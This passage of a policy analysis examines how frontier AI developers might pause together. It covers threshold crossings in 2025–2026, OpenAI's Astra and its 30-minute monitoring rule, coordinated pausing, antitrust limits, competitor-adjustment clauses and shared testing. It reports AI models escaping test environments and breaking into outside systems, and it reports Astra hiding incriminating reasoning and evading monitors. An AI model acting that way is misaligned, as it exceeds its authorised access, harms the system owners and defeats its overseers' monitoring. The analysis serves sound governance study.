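The payoff table also covers only the developers. A disaster could harm people who have no stake in either company, which strengthens the case for pausing. But a pause also delays useful products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but also predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would do real harm by postponing those cures, although it would involve no feedback loop.

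### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Mehta concedes four differences between banks and AI developers, which affect the chance of amplification in different ways.

A bank's losses automatically raise its leverage, but no accounting rule connects one AI developer's pause to another's test results, so a forced spiral is less likely among developers. Developers also have no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet to audit. This makes it harder to check whether a rival has really paused, so a competitive race is more likely.

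The risk an AI developer creates has no market price. This makes amplification less likely, because in the ten-bank example the damage spread from bank to bank through falling prices. But it could also let danger build up for longer before anyone responds, because lenders can charge a risky bank more, while nothing comparable restrains a risky AI developer.

Share prices may partly fill this gap. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI had ruled out doing so in 2026. But a share price would mainly reflect expected profits, so a pause might lower a developer's share price and put pressure on the company to resume.

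AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters, whereas credit cycles last years. Officials therefore have less time to notice that companies are responding together and to intervene, which makes amplification more likely. Banks usually get a year to meet a higher countercyclical buffer, and AI could go through several cycles in that time. In finance, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) concludes that AI's speed and use of common data will make crises faster and more severe.

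AI also has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. Central banks helped to stop the money market run and the gilt sales, but Mehta argues that no institution could do the same once a misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) had spread. This makes amplification more likely to continue once it starts. But banks sometimes take similar risks to one another because they expect a rescue, and AI developers have less reason to expect one.

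Banking and AI also differ in enforcement. Amodei has compared METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. New York's RAISE Act penalizes a developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer can choose a framework that doesn't require a pause. Weak enforcement makes a simultaneous halt less likely, even when that would be the safest response.

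### Does the analogy give a false appearance of rigour?

Mehta also considers a broader objection to borrowing from banking rules, whose ratios and buffers rest on decades of accounting and supervision. Similar numbers for AI might look precise but be estimates based on other estimates, and officials might lack the time or the will to act on them. People could then be falsely reassured by a score that is a poor measure of the danger.

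Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the function of bank rules, not their exact form. Its measures are a starting point for researchers to calibrate, and to reject if they fail in trial exercises. Bank regulators also rely on imperfect estimates, such as risk weights.

This is a reasonable defence of running the trials, but not yet of relying on the scores. The planned exercises would measure, for example, how quickly people respond to a report and how long a security breach lasts. They could show that a warning system works smoothly without showing that a model with a bad score is dangerous. Bank regulators can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, which is how researchers found that German banks' models were too optimistic. AI regulators would have far fewer disasters to check their scores against.

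## What happens when several AI developers reach a threshold together?

Leading AI developers have so far crossed similar thresholds weeks or months apart, and each has decided for itself how to respond. The nearest thing to a joint pause came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training at about the same time. But each was responding mainly to its own models' break-ins during security tests, and there is no sign that they agreed to stop together.

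### The crossings of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, models from three AI developers reached or approached thresholds for helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic was first, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards on 22 May because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI described its own preparations in June, as its models approached the High threshold, and on 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. Google DeepMind followed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached an early warning level in the company's tests.

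All three crossings fell within about ten weeks. Each company released its model with extra safeguards, and none announced a pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of these safeguards, Anthropic's bioweapon filters, did not cover conversations with its contractors until April 2026, eleven months after the company introduced the filters.

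In 2026 the main concern was hacking.

| Date | Developer | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 may have crossed its biological weapons threshold | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early warning level for such weapons | Released it with extra precautions |
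| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treated a model as High in hacking for the first time | Released it with safeguards against misuse |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit long-hidden software flaws | Restricted access; released a safer version in June |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical in hacking | Paused work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
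| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Confirmed Astra as Critical | Released it on 3 September, with limits on its hacking abilities |

Anthropic's Mythos disclosure and OpenAI's first warning about Astra were exactly four months apart. That gap is only a rough measure of how far apart the companies were, because "Critical" is OpenAI's label and the two companies use different tests.

The gaps between crossings matter because pauses have been short. If two developers cross a threshold eight weeks apart, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, and each pauses for two weeks, the first will have resumed work six weeks before the second stops. Their pauses would overlap only if one waited for the other, or if the same event stopped both.

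### OpenAI's Astra

Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. For hacking, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule this out. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and stepped up testing of its safeguards. It also told the White House it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

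At this stage OpenAI was acting on a suspicion that Astra was Critical. Confirming it took another 25 days, so a rule that required proof would have let the work continue under the old controls for most of August.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but probably not because of the Astra finding. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, links the two-week pause to the break-in alone.

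The timing supports the second account. In late July, more than a week before the Astra finding, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which would train a future version of Astra through trial, error and reward, stayed on hold for longer. The company restarted it on 28 August, after tightening the security of the training environment, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It isn't clear how much of the longer delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI was dealing with the break-in at the same time.

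*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to pause development at the Critical level until it had better safeguards, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). That is a reasonable ground for revision, though OpenAI could therefore change the requirement while still bound by it.

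On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same announcement, judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, just under four weeks after the first warning. It started with selected customers and reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

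### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced a much faster trigger for the work that continued. It applies to individual training runs and tests:

1. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it works. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine its actions and written reasoning.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern.
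3. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, staff must stop unless they have evidence that it is safe to continue, whereas most safety triggers require action only after evidence of danger. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Since 7 August, the monitoring has also covered all other uses of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

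A false alarm causes fairly little disruption, because it stops one run while the rest of the company keeps working. It also gives rivals no reason to respond. The rule is therefore very unlikely to set off a chain reaction, as margin calls or forced sales can.

It may be too slow, though, because the two 30-minute periods allow up to an hour between the first concern and the pause, and a capable agent can do a lot in that time. A similar system at Anthropic blocks the suspicious action and ends the task before alerting a human.

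The rule also works only if the monitors detect misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security rules less often in ordinary tests, so the monitors may have less to catch, but they are less dependable if it does misbehave.

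### Did any rival pause in response?

Going by *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic was the only other leading developer to have disclosed a pause in training over the summer's break-ins by 2 September. Its pause does not seem to have been a reaction to Astra.

On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's warning, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The company was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks and tools on which a model trains) for several weeks, along with some tests of hacking ability. It gave its own models' unauthorised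 actions as the reason and did not mention Astra.

OpenAI did influence Anthropic indirectly. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and gained access to real systems. It then paused the work it considered most likely to cause more such incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led to this useful check well before either company knew that Astra might be Critical.

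Some people in the industry credited "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of several developers published on 28 July. The letter may have helped make a pause respectable, but it can't explain OpenAI's first steps, which the company took immediately after the break-in.

The two pauses probably overlapped, but neither company could count on the other's. Anthropic kept quiet about its pause for most of August while arguing in public that it didn't need one. It had also slowed down in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work. A hidden pause can still prevent an accident, but in Fudenberg and Koh's models it gives rivals no reason to hold back.

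Both pauses were also partial. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that neither company stopped developing new models.

### Did rivals speed up?

A developer that announces it has crossed a threshold also tells its rivals that they may be behind. They could respond by training faster or by releasing what they have sooner. The Mythos disclosure is the best opportunity to look for such responses, because it was sudden and rivals had months to react.

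OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security professionals, about a week later, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating*. A week is probably too short to build and test such a model, so OpenAI likely started earlier. It could have brought the launch forward, but nobody has shown that it did. The model was also meant for defenders, who had good reason to want help once Anthropic had shown what attackers might soon be able to do.

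Later release dates are even harder to interpret because they reflect officials' decisions as well as the companies' own hurry or caution. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. The US government then delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made the company split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Companies can also race without releasing anything. Anthropic's August report described an internal model, Model 2, that seemed more capable than Mythos and that the company had no plans to release. Staff were already using it heavily for coding and generating data. A rival looking only at public releases would not have known about the model or how it was being used.

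After the Astra warning, one AI analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably be the first to build human-level AI if it carried on while others slowed down. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, at the beginning of September, within days of Astra, but had probably finished most of the model's training before OpenAI's warning. Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace. This suggests that slowing down put OpenAI at a disadvantage, though rivals could have pulled ahead just by continuing at their usual speed.

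There is little evidence that news that a developer had crossed a threshold made rivals train faster. To settle the question, researchers would need to see the rivals' internal schedules from before and after each disclosure.

There is better evidence that fear of being overtaken led a developer to change a trigger in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026, six months before OpenAI's rule first required OpenAI to stop, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that dropped the commitment. It argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards.

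### Restarting at the same time

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic reported that most of its reinforcement learning had resumed. Both companies released new models around the same time, which made this close to a joint restart.

The restart was less abrupt than those dates suggest. OpenAI resumed its work in stages and prioritized safety research. Anthropic kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them or install better monitoring. Neither company has reported any harm from restarting.

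A larger and more abrupt restart could still cause problems, such as a shortage of people to check the work. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR for an outside review of their incidents. Suppose three developers each need two weeks of the same evaluator's time before they restart. If they pause two months apart, none has to wait for another's review to finish, but if they all pause on the same day, the third must wait until the end of week six or restart without the review.

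The first training runs after a pause might also be unusually large. A developer that installs new chips during a six-month pause could restart with far more computing power, and the safeguards it designed for a smaller model could be inadequate for the new one. OpenAI reduced this risk by continuing smaller runs during its pause and using them to test its safeguards.

These problems are worst when a pause has a fixed end date, because everyone restarts on the same day whether or not they are ready. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. Developers would then restart at different times, depending on how quickly each fixed its own problems.

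### A plan for pausing together

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for one developer's test result to stop several developers at once. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
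3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The original developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and improves the safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they meet set safety thresholds.

Other developers could hear the news directly, from a public announcement, or from a third party, such as an auditor that tests everyone's models. Stopping publication would make it harder for others to copy the dangerous capability. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should also stop the related research.

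In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed with the general idea that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Putting the idea into practice is harder because somebody has to decide what counts as failing and which models are "similar", and their paper leaves both questions open.

OpenAI followed some of these steps with Astra. It tested the model, stopped part of the work, improved its safeguards, and set conditions for resuming. It also announced the result publicly, one of the ways Alaga and Schuett suggest for notifying other developers. But nothing obliged those developers to stop, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its conditions.

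Step 3 would also make false alarms do more harm. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each year. A developer acting alone would pause by mistake about once in 20 years. If all five pause whenever one has an alarm, the chance of a mistaken pause is about 23% a year, so each would pause by mistake roughly once every four or five years. In return, when one developer discovers a real danger, the pause would stop the others from recreating it. To limit false alarms, the threshold needs to be high, as Alaga and Schuett recommend, although one that is too high will miss dangerous models.

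The rule on access seems riskier than the rule on training, because a customer who loses one model may find the obvious replacements unavailable too. The access rule is the part of the plan most like a financial trigger that makes every firm withdraw from a market at once.

### The antitrust objection

A joint pause might also be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could see a joint pause this way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

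Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their plan, and Felstead's analysis implies a different level of risk for each.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each developer decides alone |
| Collective agreement | A promise to one another | High, because competitors agree to limit output |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | Lower than for an agreement, but one developer's failed test still stops another's product |
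| Legal requirement | A statute | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, duties to notify, compliance checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they also increase the legal danger because they are evidence that an agreement exists.

Developers could argue that they were acting for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding and claimed that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful.

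A court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't their customers. But no court has decided the question, and even a company that expected to win would face years of litigation, with a risk of triple damages and lawsuits from customers and state attorneys general. Felstead thinks this is enough to discourage an agreement.

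The antitrust objection applies much less to the 2026 pauses, because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused on their own. The law would have allowed them to pause for longer. The objection is mainly an obstacle to the next step, in which each company promises to stop if the other does.

Felstead suggests two remedies. The first is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, to publish guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. They have already opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Guidance would be relatively quick, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

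Congress could provide firmer protection by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. An earlier and longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), explores a middle course, in which Congress would protect certain kinds of safety cooperation, using existing laws on information sharing and joint research as models. Any exemption would have to be narrow, because a few dominant companies could otherwise use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

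### Proving that others have stopped

Legal permission wouldn't help much if developers couldn't check on one another. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause that others could verify. In *When AI builds itself*, which was mainly about AI systems that might soon design their own successors, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

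Anthropic set demanding conditions for a joint pause. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic thought a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mostly change which developer led.

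If two developers each sincerely promise to stop once the other has verifiably stopped, both can keep their promise while neither ever stops. For them to stop, one has to go first, or both have to stop together at a shared threshold.

Fudan University researchers noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public a few days before its statement, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and that some observers suspected a commercial motive. That possible motive is a reason for outside verification of Anthropic as well, but it doesn't make the conditions for a pause wrong.

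The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed in July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post from the next day, counted 1,224 signatures and quoted an early estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the staff at Google and DeepMind. The number of signatures later rose to 1,324, according to Willison.

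The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, agreed on less than their number suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, the approach that antitrust law makes hardest.

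On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI urged developers to work together on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They described coordination as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The letter puts political pressure on the companies, but it doesn't protect them from an antitrust suit if they coordinate.

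## Can one developer's weaker safeguards lead others to lower theirs?

Safety triggers normally require a developer to strengthen its safeguards when danger grows, but a competitor-adjustment clause lets it relax them if a rival's are weaker. If several developers have such clauses, one company's weaker safeguards could lead the others to relax theirs.

The reasoning behind these clauses depends on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Marginal risk is easier to estimate than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good data, but the estimate depends on the baseline chosen. If the baseline includes a rival's equally capable model, even a dangerous model may seem to add almost no risk.

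In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research nonprofit GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general but question using competitors as the baseline. An aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new ones to be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

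### What the clauses allow

Williams and colleagues examined the frameworks of thirteen organisations, the twelve that METR counted plus Shanghai AI Lab. At least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors.

| Developer | How a rival's model could matter, as of October 2025 | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
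| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously; judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | It might reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security | None |
| Meta | A model is critical only if a threat would not occur without that particular model | None |
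| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download | None |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and tools, which may include rivals' models | None |

Under the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a developer may protect a model less even though the model is just as dangerous. Under the wording used by Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, a rival's release could keep a model from crossing the threshold. Outsiders would find that harder to notice, because the developer would not be making an exception to its own rule.

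Most of this language was new. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024, and the other five companies introduced their versions between February and April 2025. Google DeepMind partly reversed its change in September 2025, when it removed a line that made its adoption of safety protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

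### The 2026 revisions

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

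The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. An appendix on competitors contains three commitments, two of which apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

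- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

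The appendix doesn't mention lowering safeguards, but competitors now affect Anthropic's duties differently. The old policy was strict unless a rival was lax, whereas the new one requires a delay only if Anthropic is well ahead or all its close competitors are careful. A single careless company near the frontier is therefore enough to free Anthropic from both commitments to delay, and Anthropic wouldn't need to invoke an exception or announce anything.

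The new policy is firmer in one respect, because Anthropic promises to keep its protections against biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever other developers do. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy could influence other companies simply by setting a precedent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes critics who consider the rewrite a broken commitment and ask why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't.

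OpenAI's clause probably still applies. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its safeguards from training to release, but the company doesn't appear to have published its rewritten framework by early December. The changes it announced alongside the rewrite made its security stricter.

### The developers' case

Suppose 100 people try to use developer B's model to plan an attack, and B's safeguards stop 95 of them. Developer A then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. If all 95 switch to A's model, B's safeguards no longer prevent any attacks, but B still pays for them and they still block some legitimate requests. B might protect people better by spending the money on something else.

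Anthropic used a broader version of this argument to justify dropping its pause commitment, adding that careful developers who hold back lose the ability to do useful safety research.

The argument is most convincing for protection against theft when anyone can already download a similar model, because a thief would gain little by stealing B's copy. The EU's Code of Practice seems to accept this comparison for security measures, but Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the Code also allows it for safeguards against misuse and accidents.

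### Three judgements that could go wrong

A developer has to decide whether a rival's model has crossed a capability threshold before lowering its own safeguards in response. Developers struggle to judge this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on published results that are incomplete, come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. A developer that overestimates a rival's model could drop its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

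B must also judge whether A's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them, and two different methods can protect a model equally well. B could mistake a well-protected model for an unprotected one. Developers also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone a competitor's.

Finally, B must judge that total risk would not rise meaningfully. To do so, it must define "meaningfully" and work out which safeguards it can weaken, and by how much. According to Williams and colleagues, the frameworks don't explain how companies would make any of the three judgements.

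If B had an 80% chance of being right each time, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. But the errors may well be correlated, because a company under commercial pressure has a reason to think its rival is careless and its own model is safe. Joint testing could help, and some developers have worked together on evaluations.

### When does total risk grow?

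For deliberate misuse, B can lower its safeguards without changing total risk only if attackers know about A's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models. Suppose 20 of the 95 people B stopped have never heard of A's model or can't get it to work. B's safeguards still stop those 20, and lowering them would let them through. Attackers might also combine the models, using each for what it does best. Williams and colleagues think attackers would probably gain something from combining them, and consider the other two conditions questionable.

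Accidents depend much more directly on the number of users. Suppose a model without a certain safeguard gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in 100,000 each year. If A has 20 million users, its model harms 200 people a year. If B removes the same safeguard and has 80 million users, its model harms another 800. A's earlier decision doesn't reduce the harm to B's users, because they weren't looking for bad advice and wouldn't have gone to A for it.

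The marginal-risk argument is weakest for loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two independent ones together have almost a 2% chance. The risk could be even higher if escaped models exchanged code or strategies.

### Sudden collapse

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described crowds in which each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The same reasoning applies to developers if developer A lowers its safeguards first, for its own reasons, and each of the others waits until a set number of companies have lowered theirs.

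| Developer | Number it waits for | Result | Number it waits for if B is more patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Lowers | 0 | Lowers |
| B | 1 | Lowers | 2 | Holds |
| C | 2 | Lowers | 2 | Holds |
| D | 3 | Lowers | 3 | Holds |
| E | 4 | Lowers | 4 | Holds |

In the first case, B lowers its safeguards once A has, C follows once A and B have, and so on until all five have lowered theirs. In the second, B waits for two companies to move, and only A has, so nobody else does. The average number of companies that a developer waits for is 2 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. A regulator that surveyed the developers' attitudes would see two almost identical industries, though all five developers would lower their safeguards in only one of them.

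The patient developer's position in the sequence also matters. If B waits for one company as before, but D waits for four instead of three, then A, B and C still lower their safeguards and only D and E keep theirs.

The actual clauses are looser than this example in one way, because OpenAI's clause, like Anthropic's old one, refers to a single other developer. If B, C, D and E all had such clauses, each could lower its safeguards in response to A alone, and B's decision to wait would protect only B's own users. But the clauses permit a developer to lower its safeguards and don't require it to, so a cascade isn't automatic.

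OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would limit the damage. Suppose A's safeguards stop 50% of misuse attempts and everyone else's, including B's, stop 90%. Under OpenAI's wording, B could drop to 55%, but A couldn't then use the same clause to go lower, because B would still be stricter. The promise therefore prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it still leaves room for B's drop from 90% to 55%, although B would also have to judge that the drop would not meaningfully raise overall risk.

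### Slow erosion

Safeguards can also weaken without a cascade. Suppose five developers each make two changes over several years, and each change raises total risk by 5%. Every developer can reasonably call its own changes small, but the ten changes compound to a 63% increase in total risk. This is a version of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

Erosion may be harder to stop than a collapse because no single decision looks alarming. If five companies lowered their safeguards within a month, journalists and officials would probably notice. Mehta argues that existing frameworks judge individual models and releases, which leaves nobody responsible for watching risk build up across the industry.

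### Has any developer used a clause?

No developer appears to have announced lowering its safeguards under a competitor-adjustment clause. OpenAI has promised to disclose any such change, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't made one. The evidence is weaker for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon because they compare their models with others as part of their ordinary risk assessments.

The closest case is Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic was acting on a prediction, and says in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

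Legal risk may discourage companies from using the clauses. A developer that once had a safeguard would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. It might also be unable to defend itself by pointing to its rivals. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all five operators liable.

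Competition can also raise safety standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says rivals often become interested in a safety practice once job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source, but he describes a real incentive that the cascade example leaves out.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards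 and limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. OpenAI didn't announce a matching delay, so this is only weak evidence of a race to the top. But Anthropic chose to delay even though it had given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier and its rivals were still free to continue.

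## What are the risks of everyone relying on the same tests?

Shared safety standards of the kind OpenAI proposed would need shared tests, because nobody can compare two developers' safety if each measures it differently. But if every developer uses the same test, its errors affect them all. If it misses a danger, they may all release dangerous models, and if it raises a false alarm, they may all stop work at once.

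### How a shared test correlates errors

Suppose a developer and a government institute each test the same dangerous model, and each test has probability m of missing the danger. If the tests are independent, both miss it with probability m². If they share data or methods, a danger that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. The correlation between the misses, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the tests always miss together. The chance that both miss is:

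m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

This follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two misses is the chance of a joint miss minus m². Dividing it by the variance of each miss, m(1 − m), gives ρ.

If each test misses 20% of dangers, the second test adds much less as the correlation rises.

| Correlation | Both tests miss | Share of the first test's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
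| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

In the last row the second test is useless, although someone counting tests would think that the model had passed two checks.

The same formula applies to false alarms. Suppose two developers have safe models, and each developer's test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time. The chance that both stop by mistake is 0.25% if the tests are independent, 2.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 5% if the tests always err together. Five developers with independent tests would all stop by mistake about once in three million rounds of testing. If they shared one test that made the same error on all their models, they would all stop by mistake once in 20 rounds, even without agreeing to pause together.

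But a shared test can also be safer. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model.

| | Five independent tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of dangerous models missed | 1 | 1 |
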